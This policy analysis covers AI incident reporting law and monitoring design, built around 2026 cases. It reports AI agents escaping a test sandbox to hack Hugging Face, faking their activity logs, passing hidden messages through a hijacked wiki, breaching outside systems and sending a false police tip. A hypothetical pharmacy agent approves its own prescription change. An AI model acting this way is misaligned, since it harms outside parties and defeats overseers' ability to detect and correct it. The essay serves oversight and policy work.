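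The exclusion in California's AI law covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a regulator could reasonably have argued that the exclusion did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which is broader than the law's wording.

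The regulator would also have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no test for that. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which supports the case for increased risk, but the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to cause mass harm. On balance, Snow's answer is defensible. He answered 16 days before the two detailed reports came out, so he can't have taken account of everything in them.

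State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Two readings of the EU's duty

OpenAI did notify the EU AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers disagree on whether it had to.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank CEP, that the duty probably did not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 covers models already on the market. The prototype that did most of the damage was never on the market and was being used in an internal test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes a similar view of both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents. He says lawmakers "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing".

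The definition of a serious incident is a further obstacle. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably falls outside it, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property.

The opposite reading is based on the role of GPT-5.6 Sol. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has reporting duties under the Act. According to OpenAI, Sol agents also took an active part in the incident, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

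The Commission has a broader argument, which would apply even if only the prototype had taken part. An official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

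MLex also notes that the exemption for testing explicitly excludes testing in the real world. That does not settle the case, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned this one.

The argument from Sol is stronger because it does not require a new interpretation of what it means to place a model on the market. But it makes the duty to report depend on which models took part. If the prototype had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same intrusion, and OpenAI would have had a better case for not reporting it. Neither argument fully solves the problem with the definition of harm, for which the Commission has to rely on its own guidelines. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

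Because OpenAI chose to report, no court or regulator has had to settle the question. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained to MLex that the Commission's plan to assess each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty".

### What the AI Office has done

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing in the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies requests for information.

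Those requests are the only reported formal step, and they may not be specific to the two companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and MLex reports that they went to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests in two speeches in October without naming the recipients. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much the requests are an inquiry into the incidents and how much they are a survey of the industry.

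Scannell also doubts that the AI Office could do much about a breach of the rules, because it cannot remove a model from the European market. Wilson Sonsini says the office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. Both can be right, because the company would still decide whether to comply with a request, with a fine as the main threat if it refused.

At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described it as unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the incident at all.

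### A wiki and a software registry

Two smaller incidents show how little outsiders can learn about reports under Article 55. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters.

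According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) states that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets mention the Commission's warning that incident reports are not just a tick-box exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission was discussing. Readers cannot check, because the Commission does not publish a list of the reports it receives.

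The second incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the incident but had received no formal report.

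Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its worst incident. That reading would be consistent with the text of the Act. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the use of the wiki, and an agent that behaves in an unintended way without causing harm does not clearly fit any of the four outcomes.

### Australia, Gemini and Anthropic's forms

One of OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The story was in the press by 23 September, so OpenAI had probably known since August or earlier. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

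SB 53 did not require a report, because no one was hurt. A report would not have helped Australia much anyway, since it would have gone to an emergency office in California. None of the laws in the table above requires a company to tell the organisation whose system its agent has entered. The federal guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, but it came out after the breach.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The laws do not handle such a case well, because SB 53 and Article 55 put the duty to report on the model's developer, but the laboratory running the test may be the first to see what went wrong. Unless its contract requires it to tell the developer promptly, the developer's deadline may start late. Google's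 parent company is listed, so it would have had to inform investors within four business days if it had judged the incident material to them. But three break-ins can be immaterial to a company of that size even if they are serious for the companies concerned.

Anthropic disclosed two other cases in October. In the first, it had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. The practice copy would not load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site. According to Hoefer, the model submitted 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

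In the second case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

Neither case involved a conventional break-in, and no reporting law appears to have applied. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance. The police tip fits that definition too, provided nobody had instructed the model to send it.

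The tip also shows how much reporting under SB 53 depends on luck. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model would have done the same thing and engineers would have had the same fault to fix.

The table applies the main definitions to the five cases. Apart from the Californian ruling on Hugging Face, the entries are judgements based on the published facts:

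| Case | Article 55 | SB 53 | Federal definition of a control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Gemini | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Visa applications | Probably not | No | Yes |
| False police tip | Probably not | No | Probably |

Fischer and Presta also conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws, including those that start in 2027.

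### Late detection and late disclosure

Lawmakers in New York and Illinois chose 72 hours over California's 15 days. Whether a shorter deadline would help depends on where the time goes:

| Case | Event | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | About eight weeks from the first sign of agents online to OpenAI's connecting them to the intrusion |
| Medicare portal | By August | One month from discovery to telling the Australian government |
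| Gemini | Summer | Nearly two months before the public learned of it |
| Visa applications | May and August | About five months from the first month of applications to public disclosure |
| False police tip | July | About two months from the tip to its detection |

In Australia the company knew about the breach but did not report it, so a 72-hour rule that covered the breach would have shortened the delay by almost four weeks. In Philadelphia the company did not know until it noticed the tip, and it then informed the police within about two weeks at most. A 72-hour deadline would therefore have removed only a small part of the total delay.

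The laws set deadlines for reporting an incident but not for detecting one. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore meet every deadline and have fewer incidents to report than a company that monitors them well. Drug and aviation regulators have the same problem, but they also hear from doctors, patients and pilots. In 2026, outsiders were often the first to notice incidents involving AI agents. Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own servers, and researchers found the posts on the wiki.

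SB 53 does allow some reports from people outside management. The Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The law also protects certain employees who reveal that a large developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, according to the bill text published by the California Legislature. But late amendments removed contractors from that protection, and an engineer who reported the false police tip would struggle to connect it to a catastrophe.

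### What official statistics will contain

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which company or model was involved. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The law firm O'Melveny explains that large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are confidential too.

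A total of zero in the first report would not show that developers kept control of their models in 2026. None of the five cases above would be in it, so the probability of recording incidents of this kind is close to zero by design. Worse, a zero could also mean that developers were not complying with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying at all.

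The EU has no plan to publish anything comparable on Article 55. The Commission released a template for incident reports in November 2025, so it should at least receive similar information from each company. But journalists had to ask before the public learned which incidents companies had reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, says that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make companies share the lessons with other developers.

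The public databases contain more incidents. The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the Hugging Face case as an incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. The OECD's definition lists much the same kinds of harm as the AI Act but does not require them to be serious. A reader who compared the two totals would find a growing number of incidents in the news and hardly any in the official record, but both totals could be accurate.

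The official numbers will also be hard to add together. From 2027, a single critical safety incident could require reports to California, New York and Illinois, and possibly to the EU AI Office. Unless the authorities match their records, one incident could be counted four times, much as duplicate filings inflated the early US data on robotaxi crashes. Outsiders will not be able to remove the duplicates from anonymised figures.

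For now, governments get much of their information by demanding it after an incident. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. These investigations may produce a fuller account of particular cases than any reporting form. But they start with incidents that are already known, and the EU's scientific advisers have warned that many others may go unreported.

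## How AI incident monitoring could be organised

Most proposals for monitoring AI incidents borrow from aviation. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that commentators most often recommend copying the FAA's voluntary reporting programmes. Those programmes developed in an industry with several advantages that AI only partly shares.

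### How far AI resembles aviation

Aviation's system depends on six conditions, and this table gives a rough judgement of whether four kinds of AI meet them:

| Condition | Robotaxis | Hospital AI | Chatbots | Frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded setting | Mostly | Partly | No | Only while agents stay inside it |
| Known operators | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reliable recorders | Yes | Often not | Partly | Partly |
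| Trained reporters | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusted investigators | Yes | Few | No | No |
| Shared interest in safety | Partly | Partly | Weak | Weak |

Robotaxis come closest to having what incident investigation needs. They drive in only a few cities, their sensors record each crash, and transport investigators already have the powers and experience to investigate them. Hospitals have trained staff, but they report only a small share of the harm they see, and many hospitals don't keep records of the prompts and software versions that an investigator would need.

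Among AI systems, chatbots are the least like aircraft, because people use them for almost anything and the only witness to a failure may be a teenager who doesn't think anything went wrong. Pesticide monitoring is probably a better model. Wei and Heim describe how pesticides can harm both farm workers and distant consumers, so US monitoring draws on poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. Crisis lines, schools and doctors could similarly each see part of the harm from chatbots.

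Frontier laboratories have expert staff and detailed logs, but an AI agent may be able to alter its own logs, which a pilot cannot do with a flight recorder. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs before the Hugging Face intrusion came to light. To be useful, logs therefore have to be stored where the agent cannot access them. Hoefer reports that the federal guidance of October 2026 calls for tamper-resistant logs.

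Governments could create some of the missing conditions by law, such as by requiring logs, registering operators and setting up an investigator. They cannot give a general chatbot a bounded setting, but they could closely monitor particular uses, such as medical advice. A shared interest in safety is harder to create. Governments could make developers share the cost of each other's worst accidents, as US reactor owners do, but careful companies would then help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

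Copying aviation's institutions may not be enough, even in a similar industry. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on its aviation one. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. Those figures show that a neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality may not persuade companies to take part. We can't tell from them what share of railway workers the system covers, because companies differ greatly in size. AI developers also compete more directly, and they have almost no unions, which help to run some airline programmes.

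### What the main proposals add

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET paper, proposes three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people in the industry could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report through a third channel. Each channel would catch some incidents that the others miss, since a legal duty covers only the events that lawmakers thought of, and voluntary reports depend on someone's willingness to come forward. The paper also recommends an independent investigation agency and automatic recorders that could, for example, save a snapshot of a model's technical data during an incident.

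More channels produce more reports, but analysts can combine the reports only if people answer the same questions on every form. The OECD published 29 reporting criteria in 2025 for that purpose. Sidhu and colleagues compare them with the European Commission's form and a later CSET proposal. The Commission asks for the product's identity and software version, while the OECD puts more weight on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several AI systems interacted. The Commission concentrates on users when it asks who was harmed, which would work badly for deepfakes because their victims have usually never used the system.

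The forms also differ on causes. The Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD asks whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people misused the system or relied on it too much. Few companies could answer these questions reliably two days after an incident. The OECD's categories would be more useful in the final report, after a short initial form like the Commission's.

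Wei and Heim set out seven choices in designing an incident reporting system, without recommending a single design: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident to include, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The goal influences most of the other choices. A system meant for learning needs candid reports and usually works best without a regulator. Holding companies accountable requires naming them and having someone who can penalise them. Few systems in the nine industries they studied tried to do both, so policymakers who want both may need two systems.

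In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed that the UK start gradually. The government would first report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. It would also ask existing regulators where the worst gaps were, and build a central team to monitor and investigate incidents. This would give officials practice before they had to deal with reluctant companies, but incidents at private developers could go unreported in the meantime.

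GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, responds most directly to that summer's break-ins. Its seven recommendations are:

1. Extend the duty to report to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
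6. Try out safe harbours that reward early, candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.

The fourth addresses a problem that reporting deadlines cannot solve. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a reliable identifier on their traffic might have shortened that delay if the agents could not remove it. The seventh would provide the follow-up that many hospital reporting systems lack.

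Members of the US Congress have proposed several of these elements separately. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create a voluntary database at NIST, much like the reporting hub that Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested. In June a House Republican introduced a bill that would make developers report serious safety failures, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Another bill would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve model weights and other forensic records, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

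Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them includes provisions for incident reporting and outside audits.

### A wide or a narrow duty to report

The main argument for a wide reporting duty is that the narrow duties already in force missed most of the 2026 cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite CSET's later proposal to make companies report every incident and near miss, however minor. They also note that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

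Opponents can point to England's hospitals, where reports of falls, which are common, crowded out reports of rarer and more surprising events. A large chatbot could lead to far more reports than a hospital does, and someone would have to read them.

Clear wording in reporting rules matters at least as much as breadth. Wei and Heim describe US rules that required carmakers to give the road safety regulator documents about safety defects but did not clearly say which documents counted. Some carmakers denied that a problem concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for that same problem. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari's 2023 study of state data breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

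Kesari also found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it made the companies more careful. This is evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm, although the effect may differ for AI failures.

For AI agents, the law could list observable events that companies must report whether or not anyone was hurt. Examples are an agent using a password that nobody gave it, contacting a system outside its permitted list, or altering its own monitoring. An engineer can check for these in a log. It is much harder to check whether an event "materially increases the risk" of danger to life or property, which is part of how Warner's bill defines a safety incident. That wording is acceptable for voluntary reports, but companies and regulators would keep arguing over it if fines depended on it.

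For monitoring frequent harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, random sampling works better than individual reports, as it does in hospitals. Mandatory reporting could then stay limited to rare, serious or unfamiliar events, while companies published statistics on common harms.

### Safe harbour and the people harmed

As Hoefer points out, a candid report of what a company's engineers knew may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure.

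Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes opposite predictions about how incident reporting would affect companies' legal risk. Thierer, a critic, warns that reporting could open companies to litigation. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, expects a well-designed system to reduce that risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. Both could be right, since a company can defend itself with records of prompt repairs, but records of ignored warnings help the people suing it. Reporting is therefore riskier for companies that ignored warnings, which are the ones regulators most need to hear from.

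A safe harbour would protect companies from some of these consequences if they report incidents. The objection is that it may harm victims. A family that blames a chatbot for a death usually has little information about how the company tested the chatbot. If the company could shield its test results by attaching them to an incident report, the family would be worse off than with no reporting system.

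US aviation law offers a compromise by keeping accident investigators' analysis out of civil suits for damages but letting both sides use the facts. A similar rule for AI would stop anyone from using the text of a timely report against the company or employee who filed it, but courts could still obtain logs, emails and test results. The protection would not reduce compensation, and it would lapse if the company had hidden evidence or been grossly negligent.

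Such a safe harbour would still go beyond NASA's reporting system by protecting large companies. NASA's system mainly protects pilots and other individuals who fear for their licences. The case for protection is stronger for an engineer who admits a mistake than for an employer that wants to limit its legal costs. But a company decides what its engineers may send to outsiders, so protecting only individuals might produce few reports. GovAI's suggestion of a trial is sensible, because nobody knows how many more reports a safe harbour would bring in.

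Engineers need confidentiality as well. Wei and Heim found that some people fear exposure even when a system is anonymous, and that anonymous reports make follow-up difficult or impossible. A neutral office that knows the reporter's name, and removes it before sharing the report, can still follow up. But if only four people at an AI laboratory worked on a test, their manager could guess who wrote the report, so staff would also need legal protection from retaliation.

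### The regulator or a separate investigator

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, so Fortune (2026) slightly overstated the case when it argued in August that the public knew about the summer's hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. But Hugging Face could not have found out why the agents behaved as they did, because OpenAI had the models and most of the records.

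Several groups have called for independent investigations. A coalition urged the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face incident with the help of outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Some experts want a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). In November members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

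A regulator can order changes, but it may have approved the safeguards that failed, and it would then be judging its own decision. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. People may also speak more freely to an office that cannot fine them.

An investigator that is separate from the regulator cannot force the regulator to act on its recommendations. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB, which investigates accidents, made 33 recommendations to the FAA, the regulator, and considered 11 of the replies "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One recommendation was to require a system called ADS-B In, which the NTSB's chair said could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The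 FAA may have had reasons to refuse, such as cost.

The best arrangement is probably an investigator separate from the regulator, with the regulator required to respond publicly to the investigator's recommendations by a deadline. The investigator would need the power to demand logs and testimony and to publish without the consent of the company under investigation, unlike METR and Redwood Research, which had to accept OpenAI's terms.

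Investigators would have difficulty finding independent experts, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies under investigation. The NTSB lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations, and companies are more willing to cooperate because they gain access to information. An AI investigator could get expertise in the same way, provided that its own staff wrote the conclusions.

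Although aviation investigators cannot fly a crashed aircraft again, a developer can help AI investigators by running the same agent a thousand times in a copy of the original situation. If the agent breaks its limits in 30 of those runs, the failure rate is about 3%, and investigators can test whether a proposed fix lowers it. This works only if the developer has saved the exact model, settings and tools. The copy must also closely resemble the real system, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

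### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing an incident report can help attackers if it explains how to break into a system that nobody has fixed yet. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish security flaws, which are risky to disclose, from safety hazards, which others need to hear about to learn from them. One incident can involve both. For example, a report of an agent's escape may describe a weak safeguard that every developer should check and a software flaw that criminals could exploit.

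Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information privately about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The same document says it is unclear how the agreement is used. Private sharing can be fast and frank, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies do it or whether anyone acts on the information. The agreement also leaves out the hospitals and other businesses that use the models.

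Treating AI incidents as a national security issue could increase the pressure for secrecy. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and argues for a compulsory incident regime on security grounds. Security arguments might persuade governments to act sooner, but officials who collect reports as intelligence may be slow to release even those that would help hospitals and small companies.

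The commercial case for secrecy is strongest in finance. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, argue that news of a faulty trading algorithm could cause panic or show rivals how a firm trades. They propose a semi-public database to which only regulators could submit incidents. It would cover AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. Entries would give percentages instead of sums of money and leave out dates and times.

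The idea was tested on 2,999 synthetic incidents, so the results do not show how well it would protect real firms or detect real manipulation. Leaving out the dates would also prevent outsiders from calculating a trend and make it hard for them to tell whether two entries described the same event. Publishing the quarter in which each incident happened, after a delay, would keep most of the protection and make the records far more useful.

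Delaying publication is a reasonable compromise for other AI incidents too. Those who can repair a flaw would hear about it immediately, and the public would receive a full account once the flaw was repaired or after a fixed period, whichever came first. Without the fixed period, a company could keep an incident secret by never finishing the repair. Basic facts, including the number of incidents and the kinds of harm, rarely need to stay secret. Companies probably can't be relied on to volunteer them, since Richards and colleagues found few official responses in the AI Incident Database.

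### One central body or many regulators

Leaving AI incidents to sector regulators makes use of their existing knowledge, such as a medical regulator's understanding of software that looks for strokes or a road safety regulator's understanding of braking. But general-purpose models do not fit neatly into sectors. If an office chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, both regulators might reasonably consider it somebody else's responsibility.

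Separate systems also produce figures that don't match. Dixon and Frase give the example of US states, which each adapted a national list of serious medical events differently, so nobody could combine the results into a reliable national picture. They recommend a central framework of minimum requirements that each agency can adapt. Warner's bill includes one important requirement of this kind, a single identifier for all reports of the same incident.

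People who report an AI incident should not have to work out which agency is responsible. In the US, the National Response Center receives reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards them to the right agencies. AI could have a similar office, with a central staff to handle incidents that no sector's agency covers.

Most members of the public would not contact a public incident-reporting body. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had gone to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority. Chatbot companies should therefore give people a visible way to report harm, and be required to pass on the serious cases.

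### The data needed to calculate rates

Better reports would show what goes wrong, but they would not show how often. For that, companies and regulators need at least the following:

| Data | What to collect | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Conversations or agent actions, by purpose and model version | A denominator |
| Logs | Prompts, actions, permissions, model and settings | Finding causes and similar cases |
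| Severity | Actual harm, credible potential harm and the failure, each rated separately | Fair comparison of incidents |
| Random samples | Interactions that trained reviewers check for harm | An estimate that does not depend on reports |
| Studies of missed incidents | Share of known harms that reached the reporting system | Correction of trends |

Total usage is too crude a figure, so a company would have to separate health advice from help with coding, and agents that can only read files from agents that can delete them. Counting actions instead of tasks would also help, since agents' tasks are getting longer.

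Companies have to keep logs for longer than it takes to notice a failure. Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police about two months after the event, so deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. Companies could delete logs after, say, six months unless they concerned an incident.

Random samples matter most for common harms. Imagine a chatbot that holds 50 million conversations about health in a month. Automatic software flags 500,000 of them as possibly harmful. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and 4,000 unflagged ones:

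| | Conversations | Read | Harmful replies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 500,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 25,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 49,500,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 24,750 |

The estimate is about 50,000 harmful replies, or one per 1,000 conversations. Nearly half are in conversations the software did not flag, so a company that counted only flagged conversations would miss them. But the estimate for unflagged conversations is based on only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 3,000 to 89,000. Reading more unflagged conversations would reduce the uncertainty far more than reading more flagged ones.

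If users had sent 100 complaints about harmful health advice that month, each about a different reply, the recording probability would be about 0.2%. Repeating the study a year later would show whether complaints rose because harmful advice became more common or because users became more likely to complain about it. To learn how often the advice hurt anyone, researchers would have to follow up with some users, with their consent.

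Much of the technology for monitoring AI incidents already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. This assumes that the company running the model cooperates, and it leaves out models that people run on their own computers, where no company sees the conversations. Estimates for those models would have to come from surveys, hospitals or the police.

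Privacy is a serious obstacle too. Conversations about health or self-harm are among the most sensitive records a company has, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Reviewers could work inside the company's secure systems, see only the sampled conversations and publish only totals. An outside auditor would need to choose the sample, because the company could otherwise pick easy conversations.

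### One incident from detection to repair

A pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to prepare repeat prescriptions. If a dose changes, the agent has to wait for a pharmacist to approve the change. One evening the approval service stops responding. The agent finds that its own account can fill in the approval field, fills it in, and sends out double a patient's usual dose of a blood thinner. Two days later the patient has a heavy nosebleed, and her doctor notices the mistake.

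The pharmacy stops the agent and freezes its logs. Within 72 hours it sends a short report to the central office, which has already received one from the doctor. The office gives both reports the same number and forwards them to the medicines regulator, the model's developer and the independent investigator. It rates the actual harm as minor and the credible potential harm as death. It rates the failure as serious because there was no safeguard between the agent's decision and the patient.

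The developer searches its logs for the same pattern at other customers. Over three months its agents made 2 million requests for approval. The service failed to respond to 10,000 of them, and in 50 of those cases the agent approved its own request. The rate is 25 per million requests overall but one in 200 when the service fails to respond, so the danger lies in those failures. Nobody had reported the other 49 cases, so the recording probability for this problem had been 2%.

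An engineer at the developer tells the investigators that she saw something similar in a test last spring and filed it as a minor bug. She can say so because the law protects her from punishment for an honest mistake. The patient's lawyer cannot quote the investigators' analysis in court but can obtain the logs and the original bug report.

The investigators then run the saved model through 2,000 simulated failures of the approval service:

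| Version | Agent tried to approve its own request | Approval went through |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 11 |
| With an instruction never to do so | 3 | 3 |
| With approval rights removed from its account | 10 | 0 |

The instruction helps, but the protection for patients comes from removing the permission. The agent still attempts the action about as often as before. Each blocked attempt now counts as a near miss, and the developer has to look for a way to change the agent's behaviour.

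Two weeks after the first report, the central office sends the simulation to other developers without naming the pharmacy. Two of four other models behave the same way. Their developers add the simulation to their pre-release tests, and all five companies stop giving agents approval rights by default. The investigator publishes its full report once the pharmacies have changed their systems.

Six months later the regulator checks whether the repair has worked. Across all five companies, agents have encountered 60,000 failures of approval services, and no prescription has gone out on an agent's own approval. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below one in 20,000, down from one in 200. One pharmacy software company has kept the old permissions because changing them would slow its service, and the regulator orders it to remove them.
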